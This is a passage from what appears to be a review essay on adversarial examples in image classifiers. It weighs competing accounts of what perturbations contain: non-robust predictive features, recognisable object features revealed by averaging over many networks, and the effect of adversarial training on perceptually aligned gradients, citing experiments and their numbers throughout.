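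However, besides keeping the target's features out, the second term might strengthen the features of the original class, which would make the shifted labels easier to learn and lower accuracy on clean images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* largely addresses this concern by repeating the test with random relabelling, where the original class has no connection with the label. Accuracy was 11.3%, close to guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD.

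Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise when the data have no fragile patterns. His artificial task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple linear classifier can withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was also robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image.

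Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only that many adversarial images depend on useful features, not all, so removing a network's bugs will not make it robust. They add that Nakkiran's images support their account of transfer, the tendency of one network's adversarial images to fool others. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on relabelled images and found that the architectures that learned the most were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images. Nakkiran's images fit this trend because they do not fool other networks, and networks do not learn from them.

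Engstrom and colleagues point to the 43.7% against 16.2% result as a sign that networks can favour the hidden patterns over visible ones. Nakkiran's ordinary PGD results support this less clearly. In his L-infinity run, the network favoured the visible content by 40.4% to 23.7%, and with an L2 limit of 2.5 it favoured the hidden patterns only narrowly, by 33.2% to 27.3%. Which of the two a network relies on more seems to depend on the settings, but accuracy on clean images was well above guessing in all three cases.

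### What the definition lets in

Nakkiran calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can write down another function that gives the same values on every natural image but very different values on images that differ only slightly from them. This function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset contains non-robust features under the definition.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, reaches a similar conclusion by working through linear features, which multiply the image by a fixed pattern $a$. Under an L2 limit of $\epsilon$, the usefulness that remains after an attack is

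$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ measures how much natural images vary along the pattern. The less they vary, the more a small change matters, as with the grain. Goh broke the CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs down into their main patterns of variation and found none that was both clearly useful and non-robust. The high-frequency patterns, which consist of fine detail, were the least robust and also the least useful.

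One of the two ways he could build such a feature was to add up all the fragile patterns, giving each the sign of its slight correlation with the label. The sum is useful even though no single pattern is. A predictive feature can therefore be a sum of many small changes, so the views of Goodfellow and Ilyas need not conflict. Since the fragile patterns are mostly fine detail, their sum would probably look like static too. In another of the *Distill* comments, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images from their high-frequency part alone.

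Goh's other method was to mix a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. The mixture correlates with the label because of its robust part, and an attack can reverse that correlation by changing the useless part. The mixture meets the definition even though its fragile part doesn't predict the label. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but point out that mixtures cannot explain the fixed-relabelling result. An attack on a mixture would change only the useless part, and the robust part would teach the new network the wrong class. The case for predictive perturbations therefore rests on the experiment rather than the definition.

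### Replications and disputes since 2025

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the original experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random relabelling and 33.4% with fixed relabelling. It then examined how common images like Nakkiran's are among ordinary PGD attacks. For each successful attack, the researchers measured how far the perturbation shifted the average output of four other networks, and divided this by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network, and a score near 1 means that the perturbation shifts the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would.

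With an L-infinity limit of 3/255, 39.6% of the successful images scored below 0.1, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Fooling a standard network by changing predictive patterns took an average L2 change of 0.38, less than the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed, so their limit may have favoured features over bugs. Minimal-norm attacks tend to make smaller perturbations and could produce bugs more often, but the researchers did not apply the score to them.

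The score counts anything that transfers as a feature of the data, but the four networks share the attacked network's architecture and training procedure, so it would also count a weakness common to that design. Still, a separate check supports the distinction. After the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, 95.1% of ordinary PGD images kept their target label, compared with 3.9% of images made by Nakkiran's method.

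*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extended random relabelling to five sets of medical images. Networks trained on the relabelled images beat guessing on all five. Their accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50%. The paper's conclusion that non-robust features alone must be responsible is too strong, because it did not use fixed relabelling and so cannot rule out the leak that Goh found.

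The same paper tested the effect of image quality. On clean tissue slides, an ordinary network scored 88.6% and a robust one 76.1%. On slides altered with blur, noise, compression and similar corruptions, the ordinary network fell to 24.9% and the robust one to 45.8%. Patterns that predict the label in one set of images may thus help little in a slightly different set.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that robust models do better than standard ones even on some unaltered test images, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the standard models. It also recounts a 2023 argument that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only networks trained on labels. If so, "predictive" would have to mean predictive for networks trained that way.

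### Signal, noise or artefact

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that the choice between real patterns and noise leaves out artefacts, and in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) he calls for a theory of them in deep learning. An artefact, in his sense, is a systematic, repeatable pattern that comes from the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as a lens flare in a photograph.

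One of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot isn't in the original signal, so it gives the wrong height, but it reliably shows where the jump is. Similarly, a passing train's horn seems to change pitch although the horn itself does not. Once people understood this Doppler effect, weather forecasters could use it to measure speed.

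Non-robust features might be artefacts of the way networks process images. Buckner warns that discarding them may lose information that is not available otherwise, but that relying on them is risky until their origin is known. He speculates that networks may succeed at predicting protein folding because they use patterns that are spread along the whole protein and that people cannot grasp.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman, who asked why we may generalise from "emeralds are green" but not from "emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green before a certain date or blue after it. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice the kinds of features that were reliable for their ancestors. Non-robust features are not natural in this sense, since people do not notice them. Buckner argues that this doesn't rule out generalising from them, because Quine expected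 mature sciences to stop relying on intuitive similarity.

The relabelling experiment does not show whether the predictive features are patterns in the world or artefacts of how networks process images. Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the image that correlates with the label as a useful feature, which would include an artefact that arises whenever a network processes a cat. Transfer between architectures doesn't show which they are either, because similar networks can produce similar artefacts. The medical results are consistent with artefacts, but also with real patterns that blur destroys.

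### Predictive patterns need not be invisible

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to people. They infer that explanations of a standard network cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. But brittleness only means that a small change to the image can reverse the feature. People who overlook that change in a photograph might still recognise it if they saw it on its own with the contrast turned up.

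None of the relabelling experiments asked people to look at amplified perturbations. Suppose an attack adds a very faint outline of a cat to every image it relabels "cat". A new network trained on these images could learn the outline and do well on clean photographs, and a person could recognise the outline if it were amplified enough. The network would be just as accurate if the attack added a grain that accompanies cats but that people cannot see, so its accuracy does not show whether people could recognise what it learned.

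Nakkiran gives a more realistic example. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the photograph slightly bluer. The blue tint is predictive, and people can perceive it. High accuracy after relabelling is therefore compatible with both Gorton and Lewis's superposition account and Menn and colleagues' claim that the perturbations contain features people could recognise.

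## The view that recognisable features are present but hidden by noise

Menn and colleagues think people could recognise much of what a perturbation contains if they saw it without the noise. They reason that people label training images by features they can see, such as the tyres of a car or the crest of a cock, so a network that learns to reproduce the labels must rely on at least some of the same features. An attack that changes the network's answer will therefore probably alter these shared features.

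On this view, perturbations still look like static for two reasons. They inherit noise from gradients, and each network learns only some of the useful information in its training images, so its perturbation alters only fragments of the object. For example, one network's perturbation might contain part of a shark's fin and another's part of the tail.

Menn and colleagues have become more cautious about this claim. In 2022, they called recognisable information the "key conspirator" behind a network's errors. In their 2023 paper, which keeps the main experiments and adds several more, they give recognisable features an important role but do not rule out other causes.

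### Averaging perturbations from 270 networks

If the noise and the gaps differ from network to network, averaging many perturbations of the same photograph should cancel the noise and put the fragments together. Menn and colleagues compute the average as

$$V(x)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}V_i\big(x+N_{ij}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

where $V_i$ is the perturbation that an attack finds for network $i$, and $N_{ij}$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, added to the photograph before the attack. They used $m = 270$ networks and $n = 10$ noisy copies for each, so every averaged picture combines 2,700 perturbations. The noisy copies are a cheap way to get more perturbations out of each network. The noise is weak, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for BIM and 0.05 for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

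The photographs were the first ten ImageNet validation images from each of 20 classes, including great white shark, tree frog, ambulance, teapot and pizza. The researchers left four other networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BN-Inception, out of the average and used them for testing. For comparison, they also attacked ResNet-50 alone in the usual way.

Menn and colleagues left out the clipping that attacks normally use to keep every value in the altered image between 0 and 1, because clipping makes the displayed perturbation resemble the photograph no matter what the network has learned. With clipping, a white pixel can only get darker, so its entry in the perturbation is zero or negative. Reversing the sign for display then makes that pixel bright again. They use a photograph of a lemon to show how much clipping would have increased the resemblance.

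### An inverted object, or traits of another one

In untargeted attacks, the averages showed that the perturbation contains an inverted copy of features in the photograph, which the researchers call the masking effect. For an image $x$ close to the photograph, the score of the correct class is roughly $g^\top x$ plus a constant, where $g$ is the input gradient of that score. Adding a faint negative of the features that $g$ weights most reduces their contrast and lowers the score. In one example, a frog-shaped pattern appeared in the average. Subtracting it from the photograph changed DenseNet-121's answer from "tree frog", with 87.5% confidence, to "African chameleon", with 81.0%.

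Targeted attacks produced the generation effect, in which the perturbation adds traits of the target class. When the Carlini-Wagner attack changed a Siamese cat's classification to "tiger", the averaged perturbation made the fur orange, strengthened the stripes and changed the eyes from blue to orange. A hen with the target class "cock" got a larger, redder crest and more brilliant feathers. Menn and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of similar classes because there are many ways to turn, say, a car into a snake, and when each network does it differently, the features cancel in the average. The evidence for the generation effect in photographs therefore comes from a few examples chosen because they were likely to show it.

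The masking effect also appeared with two attacks that do not compute gradients, Square and One-pixel, which try random changes and keep those that work. Averaging their perturbations takes a lot of computing time (about 80 hours for one picture with One-pixel), so the researchers tested Square on 40 photographs and One-pixel on ten. Both attacks produced outlines of the object, so the outlines can't simply be a by-product of calculating gradients.

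### How recognisable and how damaging the averages are

To test recognition, Menn and colleagues split the 200 averaged BIM perturbations into four sets and gave each set to twelve people, who labelled every picture with one of the 20 classes. The correct answer was the label of the original photograph. After they discarded the best and worst scores in each set, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

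People did not label the perturbations from a single network or the averages for the other attacks. The researchers cite limited resources and used VGG-16 to label these instead, taking whichever of the 20 classes had the highest score. They also tested how well the perturbations fool networks. To make all perturbations the same size, they first replaced every value with +0.02 or −0.02, according to its sign. The test networks classified 81.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and random changes of ±0.02 made no real difference (82.0%).

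| Measurement | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 labels single-network perturbations correctly | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| VGG-16 labels averaged perturbations correctly | 56.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50's accuracy under its own perturbations | 0.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-50's accuracy under averaged perturbations | 13.0% | 18.5% | 14.0% |
| Other three networks' accuracy under ResNet-50's perturbations | 63.3% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
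| Other three networks' accuracy under averaged perturbations | 13.2% | 19.7% | 15.2% |

VGG-16 is a poor substitute for people. It scored almost 25 percentage points lower than people did on the averaged BIM perturbations, so we can't infer from its 5.5% on the single-network perturbations what people would have scored. Menn and colleagues also found that networks give nearly all pure noise the same label. For example, VGG-16 classified 98.9% of noise images as "doormat". On a test with equal numbers from each class, a network that gives every noisy picture one label scores exactly at chance, even if some of the pictures contain a faint shape.

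The same tendency to label noise as one particular class can make averaged perturbations look more recognisable than they are. Three of the four CIFAR-10 networks tested labelled most or all noise "cat". The networks also labelled the averaged perturbations of CIFAR-10 cats "cat", though people had trouble finding any contour in them.

The results for handwritten digits are better evidence that a single network's perturbation can be recognisable. Menn and colleagues report that shapes were visible in the digit perturbations even without averaging. A test network correctly labelled 46% of the single-network Carlini-Wagner perturbations and 44% of the averaged ones. Averaging raised the figure from 18% to 57% for BIM and from 17% to 68% for DeepFool. But a digit is a few strokes on an empty background, so an attack has little else to target. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the test network correctly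 labelled 9% to 10% of the single-network perturbations, no better than guessing, and averaging raised this to between 21% and 63%.

The researchers cut the averaged perturbation along hand-drawn outlines of the objects to find out which part lowers accuracy more. The object part alone reduced the test networks' accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The background part alone, though larger in area, reduced it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%. Raising the size of the changes from 0.02 to 0.1 widened the gap. At the larger size, in a version of the experiment without noisy copies, the object part reduced accuracy to as little as 11.3%, while accuracy with the background part levelled off at 61% to 67%.

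Menn and colleagues count everything inside the outline as a recognisable feature, because people classify images mainly by what is inside it. The experiment therefore shows where the damaging part of the perturbation is, but not whether anyone could recognise it. In the version without noisy copies, the averages still showed the objects, though more faintly, so the shapes did not come from the noise added to the photographs.

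### What averaging can and cannot create

Every recognisable ImageNet picture in these experiments is an average of perturbations, so the averaging itself could have created the shapes. Menn and colleagues argue that averaging adds no new information, because the averaged perturbations still fool networks.

A stronger version of their answer follows from arithmetic. If $V$ is the average of $N$ perturbations $v_1$ to $v_N$, then

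$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^\top V = \|V\|_2^2$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the average is zero, so if averaging produces a picture of a shark, the individual perturbations must, on average, have some tendency towards that picture.

The tendency can be very weak, though. Suppose each perturbation has length 1, a shark shape common to all 270 networks contributes a component of length 0.1, and the rest points in unrelated directions. The shape then makes up 1% of each perturbation's squared length. Averaging the perturbations leaves the shape's length at 0.1 but shrinks the rest to about 0.06, so the shape makes up about 73% of the average's squared length. These numbers fit both the description that the shark was in every perturbation all along and the description that it was practically absent from each.

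It matters more whether the shape is what fools the network. The table suggests that much of what fools ResNet-50 is specific to ResNet-50. BIM perturbations computed on ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to zero but left the other three networks at 63.3%. Menn and colleagues would call much of this specific part noise, but random noise of the same size had no effect. The specific part disappears from the average because other networks do not respond to it in the same way, but that does not imply that ResNet-50 is unaffected by it.

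The paper does not report a direct test. Such a test would measure how closely a single ResNet-50 perturbation matches the averaged picture, remove the matching part, and check whether the remainder still makes ResNet-50 misclassify the image. If it did, the shark would be present but not needed for the misclassification.

In the One-pixel attack, the average of the perturbations shows an outline that no single perturbation contains. Each perturbation in this experiment changed three pixels, which is too few to depict a shark. An average of 2,700 such perturbations contains up to 8,100 changes, which is enough to form a picture. The picture does give real information about the networks, because it shows which pixels the attacks tend to change.

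Averaging also made the perturbations from different attacks more similar. On the object part of the image, the cosine similarity between attacks rose from 0.13–0.31 for a single network to 0.43–0.64 for the averages. Menn and colleagues predicted this, because the features that identify an object should not depend on the attack.

But the rise is smaller than their account implies. If two attacks' perturbations consisted of the same shape plus independent noise, a similarity of 0.13 would mean that the shape made up 13% of the squared length. Averaging over 270 networks would divide the other 87% by 270 and raise the similarity to about 0.98. The measured similarities, without noisy copies, were 0.40 to 0.58. Related networks may share some of their noise, which would slow the rise, so the shortfall does not prove that each attack adds a lasting pattern of its own. *Identifying Attack-Specific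 Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2024) provides separate evidence that attacks do leave such patterns. Its method estimates the perturbation from the adversarial image alone and then identifies which attack made it.

Another difficulty is that DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools one network, and an average of the changes for 270 networks is not the smallest for any of them. The test of attack strength moves further from the original perturbations because it keeps only the sign of each averaged value, which makes a value that was almost zero as large as every other. Its results therefore apply to the sign pattern of the average, not to the perturbations that DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner return. Menn and colleagues partly address this in the 2022 paper by setting all the below-average values of an averaged perturbation to zero. The remaining values still made ResNet-50 mistake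 a wallet for a mailbag.

Averaging one network's perturbations over many noisy copies of a photograph would be the natural way to show that they contain the object. In the same paper, they tried this with 1,000 copies of each photograph and report that faint checkerboard patterns emerged, which became clearer with stronger noise. They suspect that these patterns are related to the checkerboards that other researchers had traced to the way some networks build up images. Averaging brings out any pattern that repeats, which can include a side effect of the network's design. They do not report whether people could recognise the objects in these single-network averages.

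### Whether the outline only restates the photograph

People can name the object in an averaged perturbation, which shows that the perturbation resembles the photograph. But this masking effect may arise for reasons that have little to do with how the network recognises the object.

In a network of ReLU units, the gradient passes only through units that the photograph activates. Many early units respond to edges, so the gradient will partly trace the photograph's edges even if the network has learned nothing useful about the object. A linear classifier's gradient is the same for every image, so it cannot trace the edges of a particular one. This may be why Goodfellow and colleagues saw nothing related to digits in the perturbation for their 3s and 7s, while the digit perturbations of deep networks showed visible shapes. Menn and colleagues could not explain the halos they noticed around the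 objects in many averaged perturbations, but halos are roughly what one would expect from a process that picks out edges.

Some of the results are evidence against the idea that the perturbations merely copy the photograph. Random changes of the same size did no harm, and the part of the perturbation covering the object did far more harm than the part covering the background. On CIFAR-10, the averages for a photograph of a dog mainly showed its face, whereas a tracing of edges would presumably have included the rest of the dog. The tiger's stripes and the cock's crest were not in the photographs, although those come from the hand-picked targeted examples.

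One useful control would be to repeat the averaging with untrained networks. If a shark's outline appeared there too, it would not depend on what networks learn about sharks. Another would be to subtract a faint copy of the photograph itself, with its values replaced by ±0.02 in the same way. This would test whether any picture of the object does as much damage as the averaged perturbation. The existing control cannot test this because its random noise has the right size but no outline.

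Nobody asked people to label single-network perturbations of photographs, and this is still the most obvious gap. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that subtle adversarial changes can affect people's perception, but this finding is about whole altered images, not perturbations shown on their own. If participants scored well above 5% on the single-network pictures, the shapes would be visible without averaging. A score near 5% would be consistent with either a shape buried in noise or no meaningful shape.

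The distinction between the two effects also matters when recognisable features are used to explain other findings. Menn and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks rely on overlapping recognisable features, so altering those features for one network often affects another. The masking effect supports this explanation reasonably well. Menn and colleagues also suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images partly because the perturbations contain recognisable features of the new label.

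That second explanation depends on the generation effect, usually between dissimilar classes, such as a frog relabelled "truck". Averaging produced no clear features in those cases. Each network might still add recognisable traits in its own way, but the experiments do not show this. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) likewise describes the idea that noise-like perturbations contain class features as a hypothesis with experimental support, and aims to supply the missing theory.

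### One perturbation for many photographs

Another approach pools over photographs instead of networks. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, argue that a perturbation for one photograph reflects the peculiarities of that photograph and reveals little about the network in general. If so, its noisy look is poor evidence that networks see the world differently from people. The team therefore searched for a single perturbation that pushes many photographs towards one target class.

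Their method uses 256 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, none from the target class. It adjusts the perturbation step by step, within an L2 limit of 10, until the network gives the target class an average probability of at least 0.8. One photograph, called the seed, gets extra weight, so different seeds lead to different pictures.

The researchers then refine the perturbation by feeding it through the network's convolutional layers and averaging the output into a coarse map of activity. They amplify the perturbation where activity is high, delete it elsewhere, and resume the search, repeating this every 50 steps. With VGG-16, shapes appeared that they could associate with target classes such as "nail" and "centipede". Three other ordinary networks gave similar results.

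Jalwana and colleagues conclude that perturbations are primitive features of the target class. They judged the pictures by eye, knowing the targets, and did not test whether other people could name the targets from the pictures. They defend their refinement by correctly noting that it uses no outside knowledge of what objects look like, but it deletes every region of low activity, which is bound to make the pattern more compact and object-like than the one the search found.

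Akhtar and colleagues extended this work to perturbations that make a classifier label images of one class as another, such as ostriches as zebras, while affecting other classes as little as possible. With an L-infinity limit that kept the changes hard to see, the attack succeeded against VGG-16 on an average of 80.6% of new images from the chosen class. When they removed the limit and continued until the label of every test image changed, features of the target class appeared repeatedly across the perturbation, without the refinement stage.

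These perturbations can be large. In a related experiment on MobileNet-V2, the average L2 norms ranged from about 3,600 to 7,400 brightness steps when the perturbation size was not limited, compared with a limit of 4,500 in the inconspicuous version of the attack. The features were more pronounced when the two classes looked less alike. Menn and colleagues found the opposite with averaging, where features were least visible for dissimilar classes. This is likely because a search on one network can find a single way of making the change, while an average over 270 networks mixes many.

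### Readable patterns and predictive ones

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on what pooling over photographs does. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that fools a network on a large share of images. The researchers used PGD to compute targeted universal perturbations for an ordinary ResNet-18, which sorted ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes such as "bird", "car" and "fungus". Without any filter, the amplified perturbations contained patterns resembling dog and cat heads, birds, the outlines of cars and trucks, and mushrooms.

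To find which parts of each perturbation fool the network, they then cut 64 random patches from it, each 80 pixels square, and added them to images one at a time. The patches that fooled the network most often also looked most like the target class, again by the researchers' own judgement. So a single ordinary network does respond to patterns that people can recognise, without averaging over networks. This test does not show whether the perturbation of one photograph contains such patterns.

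Their results suggest that it mostly does not. They shifted perturbations horizontally and vertically before adding them to the images. Universal perturbations often still worked, but the success rate of ordinary ones, each made for a single photograph, fell to 10%, the same as guessing, after a shift of more than eight pixels. If a hidden bird made the network answer "bird", it should keep some of its effect when moved a few pixels, as the birds in the universal perturbations did. The working part of an ordinary perturbation seems to depend on its exact position on the photograph. This argument applies only to the generation effect, because an inverted outline would stop working anyway once it no longer lined up with the object.

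Park and colleagues also varied the number of photographs that share one perturbation, and used the relabelling experiment to measure how predictive the perturbations are:

| Photographs sharing one perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network's accuracy on clean images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The patterns became clearly readable only when about 64 or more photographs shared a perturbation, and by then most of the predictive content was gone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pooling only removes noise from features that were already present.

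Park and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that two photographs share one size limit, so each effectively gets half. When they halved the limit for single photographs from 6 to 3, accuracy did not fall (76.6%), whereas two photographs sharing a limit of 6 gave 57.1%. They conclude that searching over several photographs jointly produces fundamentally different perturbations.

This conclusion applies directly to the pictures from Jalwana, Akhtar and their colleagues, but less directly to those from Menn and colleagues. Averaging only combines existing perturbations, whereas a joint search can find a pattern that no separate attack would have produced. The averaged perturbations also fooled unfamiliar networks better than single-network ones did, while universal perturbations transferred less well than ordinary ones. The two methods can bring out different things because pooling over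 networks keeps what the networks have in common, while pooling over photographs keeps what works on different images.

Similar patterns also appeared, though less clearly, when Park and colleagues searched over many altered versions of one photograph. Perturbations may therefore become readable because they have to work despite changes to the image. The post *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, on the forum LessWrong, reports a comparable effect inside one network. An attacked photograph of a dog still produces mostly dog-like features in the network's middle layers, so the post's defence combines predictions from several layers. An attack then has to fool all of those layers, and the post describes the resulting attacks as interpretable.

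Even the universal perturbations do not consist purely of robust features. When Park and colleagues amplified one aimed at "bird", ordinary networks responded more strongly but a robust network did not respond at all. They infer that the perturbation relies mainly on non-robust features, some of which people can recognise, such as a faint bird's head. This contradicts Ilyas and colleagues' assumption that people cannot understand non-robust features, although networks trained on such perturbations learn far less from them.

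### Readability by design and by training

Feature-level attacks change the internal code from which an image generator produces a picture, rather than changing individual pixels, and insert the result into a photograph. What they add tends to be recognisable because the generator has learned to produce natural-looking things. These attacks can reveal which visible features mislead a network, but they are not evidence that ordinary perturbations hide similar shapes, since the generator is what makes the additions recognisable.

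Menn and colleagues expect adversarial training to make the features in a single network's perturbations recognisable without averaging. They argue that this training effectively keeps the L2 norm of the gradient small, and so removes noise, which increases the norm without improving the predictions.

Keeping the norm small also tends to spread the weights evenly. If two input values are equal, weights of 1 and 0 give the same score as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but the squared norm falls from 1 to 0.5. An outline with gaps would therefore tend to fill in. If the hidden-features view is right, adversarial training does within one network roughly what averaging does across 270 networks. But adversarial training also changes the network, so a clear picture from a robust model doesn't by itself show that the same shape was hidden in the noise of an ordinary one.

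## The view that the model's training decides what perturbations look like

Researchers developed adversarial training to make classifiers harder to fool, and nothing in the method concerns how a perturbation looks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ until the average loss on the training images is small. Adversarial training does the same for the worst version of each image that an attack can reach:

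$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} J(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations, usually all those within an L-infinity or L2 limit. The inner maximum is the problem that a fixed-budget attack solves. In practice, training alternates between using PGD to find a damaging perturbation for each image, with the weights fixed, and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

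*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task to show how training changes what a classifier relies on. One input value is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 values only faintly related to the label, each averaging 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is nearly useless, but the sign of their average gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time. An attack that can shift every value by 0.06 reverses that average, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first value is still 95% accurate under the same attack.

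Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a linear classifier leads to the fragile solution here and adversarial training to the robust one. An attack on the ordinary classifier makes thousands of tiny changes, while an attack on the robust one has to change the single most informative value. On handwritten digits, they found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly linked to the label, while a robust one gave no weight to pixels whose link fell below a certain threshold. So the static that Goodfellow and colleagues saw in their weights for 3s and 7s probably comes partly from how they trained the classifier.

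### What robust models show

Tsipras and colleagues also displayed the input gradients of deep networks, and those of robust models looked much more like the objects in the photographs than those of standard models. They needed only one network for this, whereas Menn and colleagues averaged across 270 networks. Researchers later called such gradients perceptually aligned.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) followed these gradients much further. The team trained a ResNet-50 adversarially and ran targeted PGD with a large budget, and the altered photographs resembled the target class. The same procedure turned hand-drawn sketches into realistic-looking animals and blurry random seeds into new pictures. Their ImageNet model was only 45% accurate, so a network can produce recognisable features without being a good classifier.

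The pictures generated by Santurkar and colleagues had mixed results when scored automatically. On the Inception Score, which is higher for pictures that a standard network classifies confidently, they scored 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator. They did far worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, so the pictures may be fooling the network used to compute the Inception Score.

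Robust training also doesn't ensure that the perturbation changes the object. When the team trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras under an L-infinity limit, they found models that relied on the background. An attack on such a model could add a recognisable savannah without changing the horse.

The effect is not limited to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over noisy copies of the image:

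$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+u)\right]$$

The gradient of the smoothed classifier is the average of the original network's gradients at those copies. Menn and colleagues did something similar when they averaged one ordinary network's perturbations over 1,000 noisy copies, and they got faint checkerboards. But Kaur and colleagues mainly used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, at least ten times stronger than the noise in the 270-network averages. The network inside their smoothed classifier was also trained on noisy images. Averaging alone may therefore not be enough to make perturbations look like meaningful features.

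With more smoothing ($\sigma = 1$), attacks tended to produce one coherent instance of the target, while with less ($\sigma = 0.25$) they scattered its features across the image. Pictures made from random seeds also often lacked overall coherence. One, for the class "solar dish", contained several overlapping dishes.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) extends the observation to faces. It studies attacks that try to reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition model. More robust models generally had gradients with more recognisable structure, and the gradients of the adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose and mouth.

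### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robust training produces aligned gradients, does training for aligned gradients produce robustness? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any perturbed images. They added a term to the ordinary loss that compares the gradient of each class score with a picture $g(x,c)$ of what the gradient ought to look like:

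$$J(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_c,\ g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

Nobody knows the right gradient for a given photograph, so they tried several substitutes. The simplest is $r_c - x$, where $x$ is the photograph and $r_c$ is either one arbitrary training image of class $c$ or the average of all of them. Adding this to the photograph fades out the original and fades in the target, which combines the masking and generation effects that Menn and colleagues describe. A more principled substitute comes from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns which small changes make a noisy picture more natural. One such change makes the picture a more natural cat, and another makes it more natural in general. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part specific to cats.

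They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Clean images | L2 limit 0.5 | L-infinity limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
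| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training for aligned gradients gave most of the robustness that adversarial training gives against L2 attacks, but it reduced clean accuracy more. Raising $\lambda$ made the altered images look more like their targets and made the networks more robust.

Alignment and robustness therefore each seem to increase the other, but it is less clear that alignment helps because the gradients become meaningful. Steering every "cat" gradient towards one arbitrary cat already gave 46.6%. Any such target is free of pixel-level static, and removing static from a network's gradients may be enough to make it more robust. Training towards smooth pictures of the wrong class would help separate the two explanations.

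### Too much robustness

Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by looking at the altered images, because they knew of no way to measure it. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed a measure in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They used a diffusion model to estimate how each pixel should change to make a picture more natural, then compared a classifier's gradient with that estimate using LPIPS. LPIPS measures how similar two pictures look from the activations of another network, and it agrees well with human judgements of ordinary images.

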